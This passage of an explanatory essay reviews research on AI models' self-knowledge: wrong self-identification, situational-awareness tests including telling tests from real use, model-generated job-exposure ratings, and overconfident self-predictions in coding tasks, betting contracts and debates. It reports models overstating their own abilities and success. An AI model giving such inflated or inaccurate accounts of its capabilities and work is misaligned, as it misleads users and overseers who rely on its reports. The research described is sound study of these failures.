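One mismatch involved an API run by the model's own developer, and the evidence was consistent with the developer supplying a newer release under the older name. A model served this way could state its true version and be marked wrong. In another case, a service that advertised a DeepSeek model produced reasoning text containing the instruction "You are a large language model, trained by Google", though its final replies named DeepSeek. The reasoning text was weak evidence by itself, because models make up instructions that nobody gave them, and the billing records were compatible with the advertised model. *Forty Questions* concludes that the evidence as a whole points away from the advertised model, but leaves open which model was answering. If mismatches are equally rare among the services that Yan and colleagues used, they can account for only a few of the 89 wrong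 answers.

The wrong names models give are clues to where their answers come from. *STEMMA* (2026) put models through adversarial questioning designed to confuse them about who they were. Those that named another company as their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People write a great deal about these companies, and their chatbots' replies are all over the internet. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) identifies references to popular services in general training data as one source of this kind of confusion. Some developers may also have trained their models on the replies of better-known ones, as Stanford did with Alpaca. Either would put sentences like "I am ChatGPT" into another model's training data.

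A model's mistake about its own name can lead to wrong claims about its abilities. *I'm Spartacus* lists claims to another model's abilities as a separate type of confusion. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers as gpt-4o-mini, a user who then asks how much text it can read at once may get a figure for gpt-4o-mini.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that better models will stop misidentifying themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked a clear grasp of which model they were, whereas four newer reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact version. Claude Sonnet 4 got its family right every time, but a year later, under a different method of questioning, Claude-Sonnet-5 called itself GPT-5. Developers evidently have to teach such facts again to each new version, or supply them in the system prompt.

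In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released a broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, with more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. Some cover facts about the model, and *AI Awareness* (2025) lists examples such as its name, its number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and details of its training. Others test whether a model can recognise text it generated, predict its own behaviour or tell a test from real use. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* page, which covers more recent models, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85% on a smaller version of the test.

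The 85% is a high score, but it is not directly comparable to scores on the full dataset because the smaller version contains only some of the questions. The score also averages very different skills. A model could do well at telling a test from real use and still give the wrong version number, so the 85% does not conflict with the confusion over names.

Models seem to have been particularly weak at knowing their own limits. *AI Awareness* summarises a test of 13 models in which GPT-4 scored 78% on awareness of social matters, while scores for awareness of capability stayed at 40%. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models understood their purpose well and their functional limits least. Those models are old now, but the order makes sense if their answers come from training text. Developers describe an assistant's purpose in every document they publish,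 and it hardly changes between versions, but its limits change with each release and each new tool, and the people who wrote the training text could only guess at them.

### What the question supplies

In the March 2023 request, the user set the length of GPT-4's list by asking for a table with twenty numbered rows. GPT-4 could have refused or put a warning above the table, but within that format it could only choose which jobs to list, not how many. If the user had asked for forty jobs, it would probably have listed forty. The length of the list is therefore no evidence of how many jobs GPT-4 could replace. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT could replace human jobs, OpenAI founder says* nevertheless reported as fact that GPT-4 "can replace humans in 20 different jobs", and only afterwards described what the user had asked for.

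The user also required a human trait for every row, which is how empathy got into the table. Once "customer service representative" was listed, "communication and empathy" was the obvious trait to put next to it, and the US Labor Department's profile of the job also mentions empathy. A model can write that entry if it has learned which traits people associate with which jobs, without any estimate of how well GPT-4 comforts an angry customer. GPT-4 might well have produced the same column if the user had asked which trait each job *requires*.

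GPT-4 may not have been answering about itself. The request asked about "GOT-4", a misspelling, rather than "you", and most of the model's training text was written before GPT-4 existed. Unless OpenAI had supplied the name in later training or in the system prompt, nothing connected the question to the model answering it. The table looked like an admission because Cheung captioned it "written by GPT-4".

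A month earlier, Pringle had asked, "Which jobs do you think ChatGPT will replace?" The wording also implied that some jobs would go, but it didn't call for a specific number of jobs or a particular format, so ChatGPT could begin with a disclaimer and answer about tasks instead of jobs. It added that "technology like me" could help people work more efficiently, and it predicted a "net positive" effect on the job market, depending on investment, education and the state of the economy.

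This reply was more cautious than GPT-4's table but hardly better informed, though many readers will trust it more for its caution. It included nothing about how well ChatGPT did any of the work it mentioned, and almost every sentence would have applied to any chatbot of the time. A model can learn to hedge from further training without learning where its weaknesses are.

The two requests went to different models, so the contrast cannot show how much of the difference came from the wording. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) changed the wording while keeping the model the same. It asked models how often they would misbehave in various ways, such as misusing a tool or lying under pressure, and how often capable AI agents in general would. The models estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

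*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that a model's denials of consciousness depend heavily on what the prompt presupposes. When the prompt told the model that it had no inner life, the model denied being conscious in 92.0% of cases. When the question was about a sentence rather than addressed to the model, the trained denial was absent. This sensitivity to framing appeared early in training and persisted through the later stages. The paper compares the model with a person in pain, who would presumably object to being told they were not. Consciousness is not an ability, so the figure does not carry over to a model's list of jobs that AI can replace. But a model that accepts the premise of a question about its inner life may well do the same when a user assumes that it can replace a paralegal.

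A third paper, *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), comes closer to abilities. It concerns models that work with images as well as text. The researchers withheld an input the model needed for a task, such as the picture, and asked the model whether getting it back would change its answer. They then restored the input and counted how often the answer changed. Their usual prompt contained a hint, so a low prediction could mean that the model had misjudged its need for the picture or that it was following the hint. To separate these explanations, they tried five wordings, one without the hint, and scored all five against the same behaviour.

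They also calculated how far the true rate of change exceeded the highest prediction from any of the five wordings. This scoring is generous because it counts the model's best answer, so any remaining shortfall is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of wording. To check the 2023 list in a similar way, researchers could ask GPT-4 for replaceable jobs without specifying a number, ask separately for jobs it could not do, and compare the answers with its work on the tasks.

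## Models' ratings of the work AI can do, checked against performance

The user behind the viral table asked GPT-4 for twenty jobs, which gave it a quota to fill. In *GPTs are GPTs*, published the same year, four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, avoided this by having GPT-4 judge 19,265 tasks one by one against written criteria (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They also had people judge much of the same work. Economists call such judgements exposure ratings and use them to study which workers AI might affect. Checking whether the ratings are right also requires evidence of how well models do the work.

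### How an exposure rating works

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. One of an online merchant's tasks is to email customers a confirmation of their purchase. One of an acute care nurse's is to set up equipment such as ventilators and catheters. GPT-4 put each task into one of three categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No exposure (E0) | A language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse |
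| Direct exposure (E1) | A chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality |
| Exposure with added software (E2) | A chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on a language model could |

"The same quality" meant that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped with the work. Few customers care who wrote an order confirmation. But a letter of condolence does not count as exposed if its reader would mind learning that a model wrote it, and the experiments with AI labels suggest that many readers would. GPT-4 and the human raters tended to have trouble rating counselling and other tasks for which a rule or custom calls for human judgement or empathy.

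A job's exposure depends on how much credit E2 tasks get, since the software that would speed them up does not exist yet. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0. The job is 20% exposed if E2 tasks get no credit, 40% if they get half credit and 60% if they get full credit. Eloundou and colleagues used half credit for most of their analysis. On that measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

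These percentages are based on time saved. A paralegal who summarises a case in one hour instead of two counts as exposed whether her firm then dismisses her, gives her twice as many cases or lets her go home early. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would help workers or displace them, and did not predict how quickly employers would adopt it. GPT-4 was therefore rating which tasks a worker could finish faster, not which jobs it could replace.

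### GPT-4 beside human raters

GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same category for 65.6% of tasks. If each had used the three categories as often as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 39%, so their agreement was moderate and better than chance. They agreed on 80.8% of tasks when the question was only whether a chatbot alone could halve the time, but this was weaker agreement because both answered no about 85% of the time and would have agreed on roughly 75% of tasks by chance. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22. GPT-4's ratings also depended on the wording of the instructions, with two versions producing the same category for 76% of tasks.

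The human ratings are not a very reliable standard either. The researchers rated some of the work themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had reviewed GPT models' outputs for OpenAI. The raters knew a lot about language models, but most had never done the jobs, and for much of the rating they did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. The researchers had also adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers agreed better with a sample of human ones, so some of the agreement came from that adjustment.

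GPT-4 was rating older models rather than itself, because its instructions described models like those then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) came closer to asking for a self-report. He asked GPT-4o whether "general AI models like GPT-4o" could carry out each of 19,200 tasks, and it answered yes for about 6,000. The question covered GPT-4o itself, but a well-read outsider could also have answered it, so the answers do not show that GPT-4o has special knowledge of itself.

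### Nine models and one question

If ratings came from knowledge of what AI can do, different models should give similar ones. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Nine Raters, One Index* with three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2. They asked the models about 44 general activities, such as selling or solving problems, in each of 25 groups of British occupations. Their threshold, saving a quarter of the time, was lower than the American one. They then weighted the answers by how important British workers had said each activity was in their jobs, which gave every job a score between 0 and 1.

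The models largely agreed about which jobs were more exposed than others. The correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. But they disagreed widely about how many jobs were highly exposed. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% according to one model and 38% according to another.

Here too, two models' scores can rank jobs in the same order but differ in level. Suppose one model scores three jobs 0.60, 0.52 and 0.30, and another scores them 0.48, 0.40 and 0.18. If scores above 0.50 count as highly exposed, two jobs qualify under the first model and none under the second. The number a newspaper reported would therefore depend on which model it used.

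Henseke and colleagues also ran one of the models again on the same questions, and its ranking hardly changed. Switching to another version from the same company changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. So a consistent answer from one chatbot isn't evidence of accuracy, as was also the case with models' wrong names.

Averaging the nine models' ratings raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96. However, reliability measures only consistency. Models that learned from the same articles about automation could share a mistake, and averaging would not remove it. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect a bias common to all nine.

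Models also disagree about levels when researchers reuse the American criteria. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how others have used the 2023 ratings, describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues applied the same criteria with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models differed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues point out that judgement and relationships with other people matter a lot in these jobs, and that a list of separate tasks captures both badly.

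The choice of model to rate occupations' exposure to AI can also change conclusions about the labour market. After 2022, pay in more exposed British occupations fell slightly relative to pay in less exposed ones, by about 2% between the upper and lower quartiles of exposure. All nine models' ratings gave this result, though the decline had begun before ChatGPT existed. But the results for job advertisements depended on the model. Once the researchers allowed for how easily people could do each job from home, seven models' ratings implied that vacancies in exposed occupations had grown relative to others, and two implied a small fall.

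### Credit for software that does not exist

Better models cannot remove every disagreement, because some disagreements are about definitions. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven openly available models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, using criteria updated for a chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. In their main version, which they adjusted to match records of how people use Claude, fewer workers counted as exposed than in the 2023 ratings when tasks that need extra software (E2) got half credit, and more did when those tasks got no credit. For example, if half the tasks in the job with ten tasks have to be exposed for the job to count, it is exposed with full credit for E2 and unexposed with half credit, even though the rating of each task is the same.

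No experiment can settle how much an unrealised possibility should count today. A model's estimate of how many jobs AI could affect also depends on how much weight such possibilities get, and its answer usually won't disclose that weight.

Mouchel and colleagues also compared the ratings with Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for. The combined ratings from their seven models were better than the 2023 ratings at ranking tasks with recorded use above the others, partly because their scores were finer-grained. They did better even though the comparison favoured the 2023 ratings, since Anthropic's measure automatically counts a task as unused if those ratings put it in E0.

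But people's use of AI for a task is a poor measure of how well AI does it. People ask chatbots for things that chatbots do badly, and a law firm may do its AI-assisted research with a specialist product whose use doesn't appear in Claude's records. Henseke and colleagues' checks have the same limitation, since they compared their ratings with workers' reports of using AI, traffic to AI assistants and other exposure measures. None of these comparisons shows whether the tasks that models rate as exposed are the ones they do well.

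### What experienced workers would accept

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, testing 41 language models on more than 6,000 O*NET tasks. For each task, they wrote up to two realistic examples, with all the necessary information in the prompt, and had several models respond to each. People with experience in the occupation then scored the responses from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without editing, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

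Across all models and tasks, 60% of responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best available models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Longer tasks were only slightly harder, with the success rate falling by about 7 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long.

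The share of responses good enough to use ranged from 69% for installation, maintenance and repair jobs to 50% for legal jobs. It was 68% for both construction and production, and 56% for computing and mathematical jobs. Exposure ratings tend to show the opposite pattern. Eloundou and colleagues found high exposure in industries that process information and low exposure in manufacturing, agriculture and mining.

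The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A high exposure rating means that AI could speed up many of a job's tasks, not that it does each of them well, so the rating isn't AI's chance of success in that job. A mechanic's job gets a low rating because few of his tasks consist of writing, but the survey left out purely physical work. The little writing he does may also be easier to get right than a lawyer's.

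Researchers could use the survey to test the ratings properly by checking whether workers accepted responses more often on tasks that GPT-4 had categorized as directly exposed in 2023 than on the rest. This would measure order accuracy, but it would still miss some of GPT-4's mistakes, because Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose the tasks. They kept only those on which it estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, so workers never saw a model attempt any task that GPT-4 wrongly rated below that threshold.

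The design also favoured the models because each prompt contained everything needed for the task. At work, much of the difficulty lies in finding the right file or getting a colleague to explain what she meant. The survey also had to leave out tasks that depend on a long exchange with another person. So although 61.5% of responses passed in community and social service, which includes counsellors and social workers, this is mostly evidence about paperwork and written advice, and it does not show that a model could support a frightened client through an hour-long conversation.

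Other benchmarks cover less work but test it more realistically. GDPval, which Mertens and colleagues mention, compares models' output with work produced by people in 44 American occupations. The Remote Labor Index of 2025 went further by giving AI agents real jobs of the kind that freelancers do from home. Lund and colleagues report that when the index came out, the best agents completed 2.5% of the sampled work acceptably. Developers have released several generations of agents since, so that figure is out of date. It is still a reason to be cautious about the 60%, because a model that can write an acceptable page in response to a well-prepared question may be unable to deliver a finished project to a client.

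### Models as judges of finished work

Asking thousands of workers is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a model to do the scoring. Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested this approach in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, using a later set of ratings from the same survey. They compared the scores that workers and 33 model judges gave to about 4,500 responses. Each judge was a model combined with a particular way of prompting or training it, so many of the 33 were variations on the same few models.

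Workers found 61.1% of the responses good enough to use. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% of them, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 97.9%, and the middle judge accepted 43.9%. Opus gave a lower score than the worker 86% of the time, by more than three points on average. Llama gave nearly every response the same score.

The judges did better at telling which of two responses to the same prompt a worker had preferred. Here 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as with the AUROC. All 33 did only modestly better than guessing, with a median score of 0.63 and a best of 0.66. A simple statistical method based only on which words each response contained reached 0.64, though it was trained on more than 36,000 of the workers' ratings, which most of the models had not seen.

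Lyu and Thompson found that a judge's skill at ranking responses barely indicated how leniently it scored them. Opus and a version of Qwen trained on the workers' ratings were equally good at picking the preferred response, both scoring about 0.60, yet Opus accepted 3% of the work and the trained Qwen about 90%. Even a judge whose average score was nearly correct could accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points too high on average, but so many scores fell just above the threshold for acceptance that it accepted 78% of the responses.

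These differences grow when researchers summarise results by occupation. The workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 69% of occupations, while Opus, as the judge, accepted most of them in fewer than 1%. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which jobs AI can do from the same responses, depending on which model marked them.

The workers may sometimes have been too generous, hurried or unfamiliar with that part of the job, and Opus 4.7 may have caught errors they missed. Only one worker scored each response, so there is no way to tell who was wrong in any particular case. But Opus and Llama cannot both be right, and neither model's score came with a warning that it might be wrong.

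Judging a finished response is also a different skill from forecasting, and it should be easier. A model that judges a case summary can read it, while a model that gives an exposure rating has to imagine what an AI system would produce. If models can't agree on how high to rate finished work, there is little reason to trust the level of their ratings for work nobody has done yet. Testing whether a model does better when it predicts its own success on a specific task would require a different kind of experiment.

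### Experts on social interaction

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, relied on human experts rather than a model to rate AI's abilities. Over five years, it worked with more than 50 specialists in AI, psychology and other fields on scales for nine human abilities. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching everything people can do. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the experts' ratings of AI as of November 2024.

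| Ability | Level (of 5) | Experts' view of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Wide knowledge and many languages, but they invent facts and reason unreliably |
| Social interaction | 2 | Strong social memory, but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Can monitor their own understanding, but struggle to evaluate their own knowledge |

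Models score high on written tests of emotional intelligence but reach only level 2 for social interaction on the OECD's scale, which also covers physical expression and perceiving the other person. Sony's pet robot AIBO is also at level 2 because it has a body and basic perception, although it is far worse than a language model at solving problems. The scale therefore gives little guidance about text chat, where neither party can see the other's face, and is more relevant to a care home.

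If models in late 2024 were as bad at evaluating their own knowledge as the metacognition rating suggests, their answers about what they could do deserved little trust. But the rating is the opinion of a group of experts, and the newest models they considered are now about two years old. The OECD calls the scales a beta version and expects some researchers to disagree with the ratings. It also says the experts designed the scales in a way that put all current systems at level 2 or 3, so a 2 does not mean 40% of human ability.

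In May 2026 the OECD used the scales to build its own exposure measure. It compares the level of each ability that an occupation requires with the level AI has reached, and a smaller gap means higher potential exposure. Gaps were smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks*, office and administrative support had an average gap of 0.8, the lowest of any major group, against 2.6 for sales. Psychiatrists were among the occupations with the largest gaps, along with firefighters, lawyers and judges.

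This is only partly independent evidence that empathy protects a job, because the result depends on how the experts rated AI. They gave it a low level for social interaction, so any occupation that demands a lot of it will show a gap. If they rated text-based sympathy separately, they might well put it higher, and some of those gaps would shrink. Models' output may also have influenced the measure. In 2025 the OECD planned to use "AI-based techniques and statistical inference" to extend job experts' judgements to every occupation. If it kept to that plan, a model's output helped determine how much empathy each job was rated as needing.

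In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) gave four models short written tasks for each of 35 skills in O*NET, and the models scored lowest on active listening. This is weak evidence that models listen badly, because the scoring rewarded long, structured answers and good listening often calls for a short one. The models also scored higher on hard tasks than on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve attribute to the length of the answers.

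### The 2023 list, row by row

The table below compares nine of the twenty jobs on GPT-4's list with results from Mertens and colleagues' survey. For each job, it gives the share of responses that workers accepted in that job's O*NET family.

| Job on the 2023 list | O*NET family | Responses good enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerk, bookkeeper, proofreader, customer service representative | Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
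| Tutor | Educational instruction and library | 61.0% |
| Translator, news reporter | Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% |
| Market research analyst | Business and financial operations | 55.6% |
| Paralegal | Legal | 49.8% |

These are averages for broad families across models of different ages, so they are a rough guide to any single job. Some rows have more specific evidence.

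**Bookkeeper and data entry clerk** are the list's best choices. In the OECD's measure, the gap between what AI can do and what bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers need is at or near zero. Jadhav and Danve report that data entry also has one of the highest scores in Anthropic's records of Claude use, 0.671 on a scale where the median occupation scores zero. Still, if about a third of responses in office work needed editing or redoing, a firm would want someone to check them before it paid its suppliers.

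**Proofreader.** Eloundou and colleagues found in 2023 that jobs which depend on writing tended to be more exposed to AI, and proofreading consists almost entirely of working with text. The office average of 63.9% is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, because it combines proofreaders with mail clerks and receptionists.

**Translator.** The link between writing and exposure in the 2023 ratings also supports this row. The workers' judgements are barely relevant to it, because the responses they read were in English and can't show whether a model's Spanish or Korean would satisfy a professional translator. The 57.4% figure also covers designers and musicians.

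**News reporter.** The survey measures at least the writing in the "fact-checking and writing" that GPT-4 named. In March 2023, a reader objected that a reporter has to see what happened. The model didn't have to do that part of the job in the survey, because each prompt supplied the facts.

**Paralegal.** Legal work is relatively more exposed to AI in the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues than in the 2023 ratings, yet it had the lowest acceptance rate of all 22 families. This may mean that AI can speed up much of a paralegal's work but leaves a lot to correct. However, the acceptance rate for legal work is based on only 600 judgements and covers lawyers as well as paralegals.

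**Customer service representative.** This occupation has the second-highest score in the records of Claude use, at 0.701, and the OECD places it in the office group, where the gap is smallest. That supports the "communication" part of GPT-4's "communication and empathy", since much of customer service is finding out what the problem is and writing a clear reply. It isn't evidence about empathy, for which the trials and Klarna's experience are more useful.

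Some of the traits GPT-4 chose now look odder than the jobs. It paired "content moderator" with "critical thinking and judgement", but in the 2023 ratings, occupations that depended more on critical thinking tended to be less exposed to AI. Software could already make reservations before chatbots existed, so it is also unclear how much of the appointment scheduler's and travel agent's work was left for GPT-4 to replace. The 2023 raters had the same difficulty.

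GPT-4's list also left out computer programmer, the occupation with the highest score for Claude use, at 0.745. This supports the complaint one person made to Newshub that the model "forgot Coder".

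## Models' predictions of their own success

A single piece of work can refute a prediction about one task, but not a rating of a whole occupation. A researcher can ask a model how likely it is to write a certain program correctly, have it write the program and run the tests. In the fullest study of this kind, from December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their own success before a task, over a series of tasks and during long tasks.

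### Before the task

In the first experiment, researchers gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, a model estimated its chance of success in one attempt, as a percentage, and separately attempted the task. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Newer models can work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, so the researchers switched this off to prevent them from solving a task before predicting whether they would succeed.

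Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most still did better than chance on AUROC, which measures whether programs that worked received higher predictions than programs that failed.

Stronger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Overconfidence fell steadily with general ability only among the Claude models, and their ordering of tasks also seemed to be improving. Even so, most Claude models ordered the tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and it is unclear whether the Claude trend has continued since.

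The experiment did not test self-specific knowledge, because nobody asked a second model to predict the first one's results.

### Contracts worth a dollar

To test whether overconfident models learn from their failures, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts and their outcomes, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

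The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. They used every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, which makes 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even on average, like one that declined everything. In general,

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

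Perfect judgement earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the others earns 15 cents.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. Its profits rose because it stopped accepting the contracts it rated lowest, and its rough ranking was accurate enough for this to help. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made about zero profit.

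All the models remained overconfident. Their average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even after a series of tasks of which they could do only half. Sonnet 3.5 could still decline half the contracts because it was risk-averse. A model that maximized average profit would accept any contract with a predicted chance of success above 50%. A model that requires 75% treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as gaining a dollar is good, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. With a high threshold, a small drop in the predictions can push many contracts below it.

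All the models kept fairly consistently to some threshold. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models base their decisions on the percentages they state. The format may partly explain the consistency, though. Each model had to write its percentage and then its decision on the same line, and a model that has just written "95%" is unlikely to continue with "NO".

The choice of tasks also limits the experiment. Every model succeeded and failed on the same ones, so a model could predict its own results just from which tasks are hard for language models in general. And if any of BigCodeBench's tests wrongly reject correct programs, the tasks with those tests would tend to be among the 193 that every model failed.

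### During the task

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. A model could use up to 70 commands to explore and edit the code. After each command, it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

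Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their own success better as they learned more about a problem, but most of the ten models did not. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so at first they got better at ranking those tasks above the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their rankings were worse than at the start. Several Sonnet models' rankings recovered when they reviewed what they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models' rankings improved as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

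Some of this overconfidence may come from faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A model that repaired the software correctly but gave the function another name would fail, and if it had given itself a 90% chance of success, the experiment would have counted it as overconfident.

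Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model had solved all of them and the tests had rejected every solution, its measured success rate would be 16 points too low, so the faults that the audit found could explain at most 16 points of overconfidence, and probably fewer. They can't explain why the Sonnet models' predictions rose during the work, because the tests didn't change, though some of the rise may have been justified. The audit also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which could have raised their scores above what they would achieve on unfamiliar software.

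OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and has since audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Very large gaps between predicted and actual success are harder to blame on faulty tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also collected estimates before, during and after the work. Some of their agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. This is odd, because an agent has strictly more information when it reviews its work. Perhaps a finished solution looks plausible to the model that generated it. Agents' estimates were closest to the truth when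 they were asked to look for bugs in the solution instead of whether it was right.

### Hindsight in people and debaters

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn more from doing a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and later Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*), both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended if anything to raise theirs.

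The worst case was Gemini with the sketches. It predicted that it would identify about 10 out of 20, but it identified fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated its score at 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, so the task was possible for a chatbot of the time. Gemini is an extreme example, though, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other models.

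Debates are a good test of level accuracy because one side must lose. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen, hold three-round debates on six policy questions. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The researchers ran 60 debates between different models, and 60 in each of three versions where a model faced a copy of itself.

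| Debate | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates that ended with both sides at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, each told its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen correctly say that it is logically impossible for both sides to have a 75% chance of winning. But two debaters can each reasonably estimate their own chance at 75% if they have seen different things, and here neither had seen the other's latest speech when it bet. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence. Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated debaters would average 50% over many debates, whatever each had seen and whoever the judges favoured. Models that averaged 83% were overconfident by 33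 points.

In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters' estimates averaged 65%, so people would not have passed this test either, though their estimates varied far more from one debater to another.

In the debates, software tasks and sketches, confidence often rose after the model produced something. One possible reason is that a model's own speeches and edits become part of the text it is continuing, and a page of confident argument for one side is usually followed by more of the same. None of these studies tested that explanation.

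### Confidence in words

Early research, such as the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was more encouraging. According to Prasad and Nguyen's summary of the evidence, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words match its accuracy fairly well after the first stage of training, but the later training that turns it into an assistant makes the match worse.

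Those probabilities differ from the confidence percentage that a chatbot writes in its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 questions from American medical exams. The typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, and all the models consistently stated more than 80 whether they were right or wrong. The probability that a model gave to its chosen answer was a better indicator of whether the answer was correct, and was significantly more likely to exceed 80% for correct answers than for wrong ones.

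A model's stated confidence is of little use if it hardly varies. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study using the Chinese nursing licence exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 232 of 237 answers, including 67 of the 71 it got wrong. Checking only the answers rated below 8 would have caught four mistakes.

### Models that claim too little

Studies usually find that models are overconfident, but there are exceptions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash debated a copy of itself, its average opening bet was 43%, or 35% when bets were visible. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it. Some tend to act as though they know less than they do, and others as though they know more.

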